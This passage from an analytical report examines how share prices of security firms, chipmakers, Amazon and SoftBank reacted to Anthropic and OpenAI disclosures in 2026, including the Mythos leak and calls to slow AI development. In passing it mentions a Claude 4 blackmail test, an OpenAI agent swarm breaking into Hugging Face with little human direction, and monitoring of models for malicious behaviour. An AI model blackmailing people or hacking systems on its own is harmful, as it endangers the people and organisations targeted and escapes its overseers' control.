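The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Economists often compare a share with its industry instead of, or as well as, the whole market. Measured against Zscaler and SentinelOne, CrowdStrike's abnormal return shrinks to about −0.4%, because the news lowered their shares too. Johannesson and colleagues call this a spillover, and it can also raise competitors' shares. When Intel disclosed delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, shares in its competitor AMD rose, so an industry index containing AMD would have made Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal loss too large. Johannesson and colleagues suggest trying several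 benchmarks, leaving out the affected competitors, or looking at prices minute by minute.

### Four traps

*Intraday lows quoted as closes.* On 27 March, Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026) reported CrowdStrike down over 4% at the opening, while Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* reported 5% and Barchart 6%. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) gave an average fall of around 6% for CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks while trading was still going on. Subtracting 1.8 points for the market each time puts the effect of the leak at 2.2 points at the opening and 4.2 in the afternoon. But the market also moved during the day, so the same 1.8 points can't be used for both times. The calculation above has the same flaw, since it compares an afternoon share price with a closing index. Options Analysis Suite gives $369.95 as CrowdStrike's lowest price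 in March. That is higher than Barchart's afternoon figure, so Options Analysis Suite presumably records closing prices, in which case the share closed down by no more than about 5.7%. A proper event study measures the share's and the market's returns both at the close, or both at the same minute.

Other events at the same time, called confounders, can also move a share price. The Associated Press connected the market's fall with the war in Iran and rising oil prices, and the market model removes that influence if b is about right. It can't remove other news about the company itself. *CrowdStrike stock* (Khan, 2026) describes reports that Amazon, a CrowdStrike partner, was developing an AI tool for sales and business development as a second source of pressure. That seems a weak reason to sell shares in a security company, but the share price alone doesn't show how much effect the reports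 had, so no one can subtract it.

A single announcement can contain both good and bad news for a company. Barchart's explanation was that Mythos might detect threats so well that customers would need less conventional security software. But the brokerage Stephens, according to Stocktwits, thought such models might increase the threats, which would be good for CrowdStrike's business. An event study measures the net effect of such views on the share price and can't show which of them investors held.

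Cases collected from the financial press will mostly show large reactions, because disclosures that leave prices alone don't generate articles about price movements. Barchart wrote about CrowdStrike that afternoon because the price had dropped. Even if developers made 20 disclosures and none had any effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one coincided with a price movement that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

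Researchers can avoid choosing events to fit price movements by listing the events before looking at any prices. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the US market didn't react sharply until a week later. Borri and colleagues used the release date, although the later date would have produced a more dramatic result in the shortest event windows.

An average return over a few companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five American financial companies. The average would be the same if one company had lost everything and the other four had lost 1.3% each. Adding companies doesn't help much when they all react on the same day, so the three security shares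 that fell on 27 March are closer to one event than to three.

This problem is worse for large companies, which matter most to the marketing claim. Suppose a backer worth $2 trillion has a stake in an AI developer that gains $10 billion after an alarming disclosure. The backer's shares should rise by 0.5%. If their daily returns, excluding market-wide moves, have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the average reaction would need 36 such disclosures to reach a t-statistic of 2. A real gain to the developer could therefore go unnoticed in the backer's share price for years, and a flat price on the day is weak evidence that investors were unimpressed.

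### What an ordinary model release does

A disclosure that comes with a new model needs a further comparison, because investors may be reacting to the model. Borri and colleagues provide one based on weekly growth in AI use, which they measured with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They estimated how closely each listed American company's shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for overall market movements. They then sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure and calculated the return on holding the most exposed fifth while betting against the least exposed fifth.

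The events were 29 "frontier releases" by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026, and 36 releases by other developers. The table gives the average difference between the most and least exposed companies, in percent, with t-statistics in brackets. Day 0 is the day of the release, or the next trading day if the market was closed.

| Releases | Adjustment | Days −1 to +1 | Days 0 to +1 | Days 0 to +5 |
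|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 frontier | None | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.70 (1.95) | 1.73 (3.31) |
| 29 frontier | Market model | 1.09 (2.21) | 0.68 (1.78) | 1.23 (2.12) |
| 29 frontier | Five factors and momentum | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.93 (1.80) |
| 36 others | None | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.98 (2.60) |
| 36 others | Market model | 0.29 (0.86) | 0.19 (0.78) | 0.71 (1.75) |
| 36 others | Five factors and momentum | 0.28 (1.19) | 0.15 (0.86) | 0.25 (0.72) |

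The "five factors and momentum" rows also remove known patterns in share prices, such as the tendency of shares that have done well recently to keep doing well. With that adjustment, the estimates for frontier releases are not statistically significant by the usual standard in any window, though Borri and colleagues count the 0.93 as significant on a looser one. Every frontier estimate is positive, so a real gain is likely, but its size depends heavily on the adjustment. The exposed companies also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, and had begun to pull ahead before the release dates, so some of the 1.73% would have come anyway.

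This is a useful baseline for the marketing claim. If AI-exposed shares gain about 1% in the week after an alarming system card, that is roughly what they do after any major release. But the study doesn't separate alarming releases from others, so Claude 4, with its blackmail test, counts the same as Meta's Llama 3. The list ends on 5 March 2026, before the Mythos leak. The exposed companies also aren't mainly AI developers or their backers. The highest-ranked is AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise, and the travel company Expedia is near the top.

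The 29 releases are probably too few to show whether alarming ones affect the share price differently from calm ones. The t-statistic of 3.31 implies that the six-day return had a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points across releases. If eight releases counted as alarming, their average return would have to exceed that of the other 21 by about 2.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than the average gain across all 29.

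### Studies of AI incidents and AI risk

No one seems to have published an event study of AI developers' own danger disclosures. The closest studies cover incidents, AI risk in the news, or Anthropic's product announcements.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced the companies' value. This is a far better sample than five financial firms. The result suggests that investors mark down a company when its AI fails customers, and that real incidents don't work as advertising. But a developer that finds a fault in a test and reports it is in a different position.

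*AI Agents in Financial Markets* comes closer to the right company.

A 2026 paper includes a small event study of 31 companies around news in early 2026, including an Anthropic announcement on 27 January. The clearest reaction came around 24 February. Trading roughly doubled in eight older service vendors, which AI agents might replace, but it also roughly doubled in the seven software and infrastructure companies used as a control group. The vendors' returns were close to zero on average. The news was about what AI could do for customers, not about its dangers.

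Another approach is to test whether shares that are sensitive to news of AI risk earn unusual returns over the long run. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, built daily measures of such news from 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles published between 2016 and 2025. Only the measure labelled misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares that moved most closely with it outperformed those that moved least closely with it by about half a percent a month. Its peaks came mainly from coverage of AI laws and policy, such as the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks it reflects uncertainty about regulation. Malicious use, the category closest to a capability finding, had no reliable effect. Safety failures, the category where the blackmail test would belong, didn't produce a usable measure.

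Disclosing a risk might also help a company by limiting the fall in its share price after a later incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite research by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. A developer could therefore benefit from a warning even if it attracted no customers. However, these disclosures were warnings to investors, and companies that give them may differ in other ways from companies that don't.

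Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and they suggest studying share returns in future work. Testing the marketing claim that way would be difficult because they had to leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not registered with the regulator. They had linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

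## Cybersecurity and software shares after reports of dangerous hacking ability

Three times in early 2026, investors learned that an Anthropic model had become better at finding flaws in software. Each time, shares of cybersecurity companies, whose business depends on such flaws, moved sharply. Anthropic presented the ability as a product in February, a leaked draft presented it as a danger in March, and Anthropic officially described it as a danger in April. Investors therefore received similar news both with and without a warning, and their responses can be compared. If security shares fell as far over the product as over the warnings, investors were probably reacting to expected competition, and the warnings added little to the fall.

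### February: a product without a warning

On Friday 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) explains that most older scanners check code against a database of rules describing known kinds of flaw. According to Quinn's *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, Anthropic said its tool traced how data moves through a program, as a human researcher would, and had already found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. The tool was available only to business customers, as a preview, and could not detect or stop a live break-in.

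Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. in New York, and cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* quotes a Bloomberg report from that afternoon that CrowdStrike was down as much as 6.5% and Okta, which sells login security, was down 5.7%. By the close, CrowdStrike had lost almost 8%, Okta 9.2% and Cloudflare a little over 8%. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF fell 4.9% to its lowest level since November 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026).

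Losses were worse on Monday, when CrowdStrike closed down another 9.8%, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026). Investors traded 15 million of its shares, more than on any other day up to mid-May. During the session, Singh reported for Reuters that CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler were each down about 11%. By Tuesday evening CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17% since the launch, according to Benzinga, compared with 13% for Okta, 11% for Zscaler and 6% for SentinelOne.

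Nearly everyone attributed the fall to fear of competition. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, replied on LinkedIn that the new tool and his own products "address different problems". An analyst at the brokerage Baird called the fall a continuation of a "panic-driven, narrative-led selloff" that had hit legal and software companies earlier in the month, after Anthropic released similar add-ons for those fields. A Barclays analyst didn't regard the tool as competition for any company they covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*. In *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, the research firm Forrester said investors were partly right. It pointed to JFrog, which lost nearly a quarter of its value in one session and sells specialised software supply chain controls of the kind AI agents could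 replace.

Palo Alto Networks, the other large security company in this story, lost over 10% that week, but Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of the loss to a weak quarterly report some days before the launch. Its shares fell only 1.5% that Friday.

IBM's shares fell more than 13% on the Monday, after Anthropic claimed that Claude could quickly modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use on IBM's mainframes. A claim that the model could do a harmless job cheaply was enough to cause that fall, so the February falls can be explained without alarm about dangerous abilities.

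### March: a danger that Anthropic hadn't meant to announce

CrowdStrike had made up its February losses by 5 March. On Thursday 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left about 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible (Sharecast News, 2026). One was a draft blog post that described Claude Mythos as "by far the most powerful AI model" Anthropic had developed. The draft reported high scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and warned of security risks. According to *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks* (Nath, 2026), a summary of press reports, the risks described in the draft were supposedly unprecedented.

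Reports of CrowdStrike's fall on Friday 27 March range from 4% to almost 8%, and most are accurate for the moment they describe. The table lists them in order, with opening and closing figures calculated from Stoculator's prices.

| Time on 27 March | CrowdStrike, against Thursday's close |
|---|---|
| Before the market opened | −6.0% |
| First trade | −5.5% |
| Late morning | −5% |
| Lowest price of the day | −7.8% |
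| Close | −5.9% |

The pre-market figure came from Zerohedge via DigitalToday, and the late-morning figure from Stocktwits. CrowdStrike's lowest price also appears in Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026), along with lows for Tenable (down over 13%), Zscaler (9.5%) and Palo Alto (8.2%). Eleven days later, Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reported that CrowdStrike lost 7% "in a single session", which matches neither the low nor the close.

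CrowdStrike's closing loss was 5.9%, slightly more than the 5.7% estimated earlier from the lowest price in March. Measuring both the share and the index at the close gives an abnormal return of −4.1%, almost the same as before. That is modest for this share, which had lost 4.9% on the Tuesday of the same week, two days before Fortune published anything.

Traders again talked about competition. DigitalToday reported concern that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would take business from security vendors and push down their prices. The brokerage XTB explained the fall to its clients by describing Claude Code Security, the tool Anthropic had launched five weeks earlier, as though the leak had been about that tool. This mix-up suggests that at least some investors grouped the dangerous model with the commercial product.

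The brokerage Stephens thought investors had misread the draft, taking "cyber capabilities" to mean that the model could replace security software when the phrase referred to misuse of the model. Stephens expected such models to increase cyber threats, so on this view the shares should have risen. They recovered the whole loss within three trading days.

### April: up on Tuesday, down on Thursday

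Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. It restricted the release, called Project Glasswing, to chosen companies so that they could repair flaws in their own systems (Fortune, 2026). Security shares had usually fallen when Anthropic announced something, as Stocktwits observed in *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*, but shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, both launch partners, rose this time.

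The table shows daily changes in closing share prices. The figures for Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, come from KlickAnalytics' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)* (2026) and a later page on the same site. Two of the figures for Palo Alto are calculated from reported prices.

| Date | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 April | +6.2% | nearly +5% | +0.5% |
| Wednesday 8 April | +0.8% | about +2.3% | +3.5% |
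| Thursday 9 April | −7.5% | −3.9% | +5.6% |
| Friday 10 April | −4.0% | −6.7% | +2.0% |

Other news could account for some of Tuesday's gains. On Monday CrowdStrike (2026) had raised its share buyback limit by $500 million, which tends to support the price. JPMorgan named Palo Alto its top pick among security companies. Bloomberg's *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026), published Tuesday morning, included an investor's argument that people selling security shares would regret it. But CrowdStrike opened Tuesday slightly below Monday's close and made its entire 6.2% gain during the day, so the buyback news probably wasn't the main cause.

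Wednesday's figures vary with the time of day. AlphaStreet's *CrowdStrike Holdings Shares Jump 5.3%* (2026) attributed the jump to Project Glasswing, but most of the gain had disappeared by the close of trading. News of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran had also lifted prices overnight, according to Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* (2026).

US software shares fell on Thursday, two days after the announcement. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) connected the fall with Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. Someone Reuters interviewed inferred the model's power from the vulnerabilities, starting with "If Mythos is that strong and that powerful". This is the reasoning critics of Anthropic have in mind, where a person hears about a danger and concludes that the model is good.

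Investors had several other reasons to sell that day. Meta had just unveiled a new model, Anthropic had launched tools for building agents, and Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against shares, had commented on competitive threats to software companies. *Software stocks selloff* (2026) lists all three ahead of the fears about Mythos. *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026) notes that an analyst had also downgraded Zscaler, which fell furthest among the security companies.

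Software shares had already been falling all year. The main software fund lost 3.9% on Thursday and had lost more than 27% since January, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). An index of subscription software companies was down almost 40% for the year. Snowflake, which mainly stores and analyses data, fell 11.8%, the most of any share whose closing price appears in CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. A model that writes software well, or a competitor's new tools for agents, would be a better reason to sell a database company than a model that breaks into computers.

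The losses deepened on Friday. According to XTB (2026), CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were both down about 7% during the session, and CrowdStrike recovered to close 4.0% lower. Palo Alto recovered little and closed down 6.7% at $155.73, according to Equibles' *Palo Alto Networks Inc* (2026).

Anyone who wants to describe "the reaction to Mythos" therefore has to choose a window, and the choice decides the answer. These are CrowdStrike's total returns, with no adjustment for the market, from the close on Monday 6 April:

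| Measured up to | Change since 6 April |
|---|---|
| 7 April | +6.2% |
| 8 April | +7.0% |
| 9 April | −1.0% |
| 10 April | −4.9% |
| 20 April | +8.7% |

An event study would suggest that the warning helped CrowdStrike's shares if it used a one-day window after the announcement, but hurt them if it used a three-day window. The shorter window is more defensible because it excludes Thursday's news about Meta, Burry and agents. But it still combines the effect of the danger with the effect of CrowdStrike being named a partner.

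### Partners and outsiders

Thursday's losses are mixed evidence on whether being a partner protected a company. The partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto fell 5.7% on average, while the three non-partners in CRN's list, Zscaler (−11.4%), Cloudflare (−8.6%) and SentinelOne (−5.4%), fell 8.5% on average. Excluding Zscaler, which had been downgraded, the non-partners' average loss was 7.0%, 1.3 points more than the partners'. SentinelOne, which had no access to Mythos, lost less than CrowdStrike, which had access.

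Friday's trading seems to fit the idea better. Cloudflare fell more than 13% during the day and was heading for its worst loss since May 2024, according to *NET Stock Heads For Worst Drop In Over 2 Years* (Suresh, 2026). The two partners were down about 7% at one point. These are all intraday figures, so they are at least roughly comparable. However, Cloudflare's main business is carrying and protecting internet traffic, and it was part of a wider sell-off among subscription software companies that day.

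The partnership probably helped the partners' shares on Tuesday, when investors learned of it, but by Friday's close both were 4% or 5% below their prices before the announcement. The comparison also covers only two partners and three other security companies, so one analyst's opinion of Zscaler changes the result by more than half.

Microsoft was also in Project Glasswing, and its shares fell on Thursday as well. Perhaps investors thought access to Mythos gave a software company only a temporary advantage. CRN suggested the fall might surprise people, given how many large companies were working with Anthropic. But Anthropic already sold a security product, and could easily be competing with its April partners by the autumn.

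### Amazon and Alphabet

Anthropic's publicly traded investors matter more to the marketing claim than the security firms do. Amazon fell 4.0% on 27 March, the day after the Mythos draft became news, nearly twice as much as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. It rose 12.0% in the week of the official announcement. A second table of daily prices, *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN)* (2026), has the same closes for April. If Mythos caused these changes, the warning lowered Amazon's share price when it leaked and raised it when Anthropic repeated it.

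The share price moves on Thursday 9 April seem at first to support the marketing claim more strongly than those on any other day in the record. Software shares fell, supposedly because Mythos was so powerful, while shares in a company that owns part of its maker rose 5.6%. An investor moving money from the likely losers to the likely winners would produce this pattern.

Most of Amazon's 12% rise over the four days must have had causes other than its ties to Anthropic. Amazon is worth more than $2 trillion, so the rise added at least $240 billion. Even if Amazon owned a fifth of Anthropic, Anthropic would have had to become $1.2 trillion more valuable to account for it. Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic and could profit from its growth that way, but not on anything like this scale. The wider market was rising too, and Borri and colleagues found that AI-exposed shares tend to gain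 after any major model release. On Tuesday, when the news about Mythos was fresh, Amazon gained 0.46%. A $10 billion increase in the value of its stake would produce a gain of about that size, but so could ordinary daily trading.

Alphabet's share price that week would be a poor second test. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and was a partner in Project Glasswing through Google, but it also makes Gemini, which competes with Claude. A powerful Mythos would raise the value of its stake and threaten its own product, and the two effects can't be separated in a single share price.

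### The recovery

Security shares recovered quickly. On 20 April CrowdStrike closed above its 8 April level, and Palo Alto had done the same by 21 April, according to daily prices from Stock Alarm (2026). Both had the best month in their history in May, when CrowdStrike gained 64% and Palo Alto 57%, according to Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026).

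24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike Sinks 9% as Earnings Beat Falls Short of Lofty Expectations* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike shares rose 97% from their low on 10 April to 3 June. Measured from the day before the Mythos announcement, the rise was 88%. The shares then fell about 8% in early trading on 4 June because the company's profits, though higher than analysts had forecast, were still lower than investors had expected.

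By then the outlook for security companies had improved. Anita Ramaswamy of The Information wrote in late April that if there was ever a time to buy shares like CrowdStrike's, this was it, citing Mythos and recent hacks at two startups, Mercor and Vercel. In its results of 3 June, CrowdStrike (2026) referred to "the Mythos moment" and reported that new subscriptions had added $256 million in annual recurring revenue, a first-quarter record and 32% more than a year before. Palo Alto Networks (2026) said that progress in AI had made security feel more urgent to customers. More than 1,200 customers contacted Palo Alto about security after Mythos, leading to 800 meetings in six weeks, according to a Benzinga summary of a CNBC report.

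These companies have an incentive to tell investors that AI is good for them. CrowdStrike's record quarter ended on 30 April, only about three weeks after the announcement, and large companies rarely buy security software that quickly. The 1,200 calls are better evidence because customers made them after the news and Palo Alto linked them to it, though the calls may not lead to sales and some of those customers would have called anyway.

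### Proof of power, fear of replacement, fear of attack

Fear of replacement explains the February and March falls well. Investors thought Anthropic would sell, or give away with Claude, something customers had been buying elsewhere. CFA UK's *CyberSecurity* (2026), a post by a member of the British investment professionals' society, describes a related fear, that AI will outpace existing defences and make them obsolete whether or not Anthropic sells a substitute.

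Fear of more attacks explains the recovery better, because companies will spend more on protection if anyone with a good model can break into them. This explanation fits Tuesday's gains and the May rally, and Stephens had argued for it in March, while the shares were still falling. BTIG, another brokerage, said in April that investors had misjudged what Mythos would do, according to Suresh.

Neither fear gives the marketing claim much support. Fear of replacement requires a capable product but no warning. CrowdStrike's worst two days came in February, when its shares fell nearly 17% over the launch of Claude Code Security without any warning. They fell 5.9% on the day after the leak and about 11% over the two bad days in April. Fear of attack needs the warning, or at least is strengthened by it, but the extra spending goes to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto. Anthropic may receive some of it if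 they build on its models.

The marketing claim holds only if investors take the danger as proof of power and value Anthropic more highly than they would have after a plain statement of the same ability. Reuters' interviewee did take the danger as proof of power, but the February comparison is evidence against the higher valuation. The 500 flaws that Claude Code Security had found also demonstrated capability, and Anthropic presented them as a selling point. Investors reacted more strongly to them than to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic presented as a threat.

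The comparison has weaknesses. February's news may have surprised investors in a way that later news couldn't, and a tool that customers could already try was a more immediate threat to CrowdStrike than a model Anthropic was refusing to sell. Both differences would make the reaction to Mythos smaller even if the warning itself had some effect. A smaller fall in CrowdStrike's shares also doesn't rule out a larger rise in the value of Anthropic, whose shares weren't traded on a stock exchange that spring.

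## AI shares after incidents, pauses and calls to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 4,000 words arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up. Anthropic launched no product with it. Investors had spent much of the year guessing which companies AI would replace, and now had to consider that AI might advance more slowly than expected.

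According to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, Amodei's main worries were that AI systems were getting better at improving themselves and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without much human direction. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators examine its models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right".

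In an interview that Fortune published the same Saturday, Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because with "everything happening with safety" this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Anyone who sold shares connected with OpenAI on Monday could have been responding to either announcement.

### Monday 14 September

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares that day, so investors could only trade shares in companies that supply them, own part of them or compete with them. The American figures below are closing prices from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Intel's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, those for security companies from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026), and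 SoftBank's from Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*.

| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI | −10.7% |
| PHLX index of chip companies | −5.9% |
| Intel | about −6% |
| Micron | more than −5% |
| AMD and Broadcom | more than −4% each |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.29% |
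| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software | between +4% and +7.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.3% |
| SentinelOne | +14.6% |
| Zscaler | +16.8% |

Some smaller suppliers did worse than Nvidia. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, lost 12.5%, and the chip designer Arm lost 9.3%. The day's fall cut the chip index's gain for the year from about 67% to 57%, which is little evidence that investors thought the AI boom was over.

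Press reports of the fall in SoftBank's shares range from 10% to 14%. Chan (2026), in *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*, reported 11.2% for the Associated Press shortly before the close. Mint's headline figure of 14% doesn't match the prices in its article, where the day's low of ¥5,678 is 13.2% below Friday's close of ¥6,540. The shares opened 10% down, so nearly all of the fall came before the first trade, as one would expect after investors had a whole weekend to consider the news.

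The main indices fell only slightly, but individual shares made large moves in both directions. In Tokyo, Mint's *Japans Nikkei slumps as AI leaders raise safety concerns; Topix gains* (2026) reported that 160 of the Nikkei's 225 companies had risen and 64 had fallen in early trading, with the computer services providers NEC and Nomura Research Institute up more than 6%. The Nikkei still closed 0.81% lower, because a few expensive technology shares weigh heavily in it, while the broader Topix gained 0.74%, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026).

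### Other reasons to sell

Investors had other worries on Monday besides AI. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at about 90%. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline after an attack, pushing up oil prices. High interest rates reduce what investors will pay for profits years away, and Deutsche Bank pointed out that this makes the high valuations of AI shares harder to justify, according to the Dow Jones market report *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer*.

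But investors also value software companies on distant profits, and those shares rose. Interest rates and oil can help explain why the whole market fell by half a percent, but not why Zscaler gained 16.8% while Arm lost 9.3%. Under the market model, even if chip shares usually moved twice as far as the S&P 500, the market's decline would account for only about one percentage point of the chip index's 5.9% fall.

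Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) listed communication services as the best sector in the S&P 500, with a gain of 2.79%. Alphabet and Meta dominate that sector, so at least one of them probably rose, although Meta had been down more than 1% before the market opened. Both spend heavily on chips and data centres, and a slower race would let them spend less. These savings explain the gain better than the marketing claim, which could attribute it to the essay making Alphabet's stake in Anthropic more valuable. The savings would be far larger than any plausible one-day change in the value of that stake.

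### SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, expected to have put close to $65 billion into OpenAI by October 2026, so its stock was the nearest thing to an OpenAI share that people could buy on an exchange. According to National Herald's *SoftBank shares tumble on reports of possible delay to OpenAI IPO*, an OpenAI listing mattered so much to SoftBank's shareholders because it would set a public price for the stake and could narrow the gap between SoftBank's share price and the value of what it owns.

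Xinhua's analysts in Tokyo blamed SoftBank's fall on Altman's statement about the listing. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar thought it probably reflected the chance that regulators, and perhaps further cases of models escaping control, would slow AI development. Yugo Tsuboi of Daiwa Securities described a worry that OpenAI might be worth less than expected, which either announcement could have caused.

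SoftBank's shares had already fallen on news of a possible delay to OpenAI's listing that came with no warning about AI's dangers. On Thursday 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. The reasons were about price. Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, shares in Musk's SpaceX had dropped after its own listing that month, and OpenAI's advisers doubted that small investors would be enthusiastic, according to a Chinese summary, 券商中国's *利空突袭，万亿巨头，突然跳水！啥情况？* (2026). SoftBank fell more than 13% during Friday's session and closed down 12.5%, according to Reuters' *Japan's Nikkei ends 4 percent lower as SoftBank tanks on OpenAI*.

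| | 26 June | 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| News about OpenAI's listing | Possible delay, from unnamed insiders | No listing in 2026, from Altman |
| Call to slow down | No | Yes |
| SoftBank | −12.5% | −10.7% |
| Topix | −1.3% | +0.7% |
| SoftBank minus Topix | −11.2 points | −11.5 points |
| Kioxia, a maker of memory chips | −11.2% | about −6% |
| Advantest, a maker of chip-testing equipment | −9.6% | more than −2% |

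The two falls are almost equal relative to the Topix. The simplest explanation is that investors were responding to the listing both times and the call to slow down had almost no effect.

That reading has two problems. The June report had already told investors about the delay, so Altman's statement should have been partly old news by September, and the warning may explain some of September's equal fall. The June fall also came on a much worse day for AI shares in general. Hammer, in *SoftBank crasht zweistellig*, lists other causes, among them a 6% fall in Apple's shares after it raised prices and blamed the cost of components. Compared with Advantest instead of the Topix, SoftBank did about 3 points worse in June and 8 or 9 points worse in September, which means that the September news hurt SoftBank in particular.

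SoftBank's OpenAI stake and its debts set it apart. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, describes a Bloomberg report on the same Monday that SoftBank had borrowed $11.87 billion to pay for its investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought. SoftBank was also meeting investors about selling high-risk bonds. A company that borrows this much against one asset loses a lot when people doubt that asset, whatever the reason.

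The June comparison includes some safety news too. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to a few partners first, at the US government's request, with officials approving each customer's access. This was public that day, but nobody quoted in the coverage gave it as a reason for selling SoftBank.

When SoftBank's shares were down 13.8% on 26 June, the company had lost ¥5.6 trillion in market value, or roughly $36 billion at the exchange rate Mint used in September. That is more than half of what SoftBank was putting into OpenAI. A delay of some months in the listing can't by itself explain a loss that large, so investors must also have been marking down OpenAI, SoftBank's other holdings or its ability to carry its debts. SoftBank's share price therefore exaggerates the effect of news about OpenAI and also reflects many other factors.

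### What analysts expected a slowdown to do

Chipmakers sell most of their best products to companies racing each other to build better models. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* quotes Adam Crisafulli of the investment adviser Vital Knowledge, who said the "pick and shovel" companies that supply the boom were suffering most. Kathleen Brooks of the brokerage XTB thought the chief executives' unusual agreement might signal the end of the enormous spending on data centres.

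Others doubted that much would change. Joel Brookhart, who covers AI companies at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no material slowdown. He relied on the distinction between training, which uses chips to make a new model, and inference, which uses them to answer customers' requests. A pause would stop only training, delaying the next models while current ones kept serving customers.

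The precautions that come with a slowdown can increase demand for chips. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began running extra software to watch its models for malicious behaviour, and that this software used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. She noted that the cost could eventually force OpenAI to raise its prices. Developers may therefore buy fewer chips for training and more for monitoring, and the net effect on demand depends on how long any pause lasts.

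President Trump also rejected the warnings, and China's participation was in doubt. Mint's *Japanese stocks* reported questions about how far competing companies would hold back their most profitable products. A share price reflects the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 5.9% fall in the chip index could mean that investors expected a mild slowdown or saw a small chance of a severe one.

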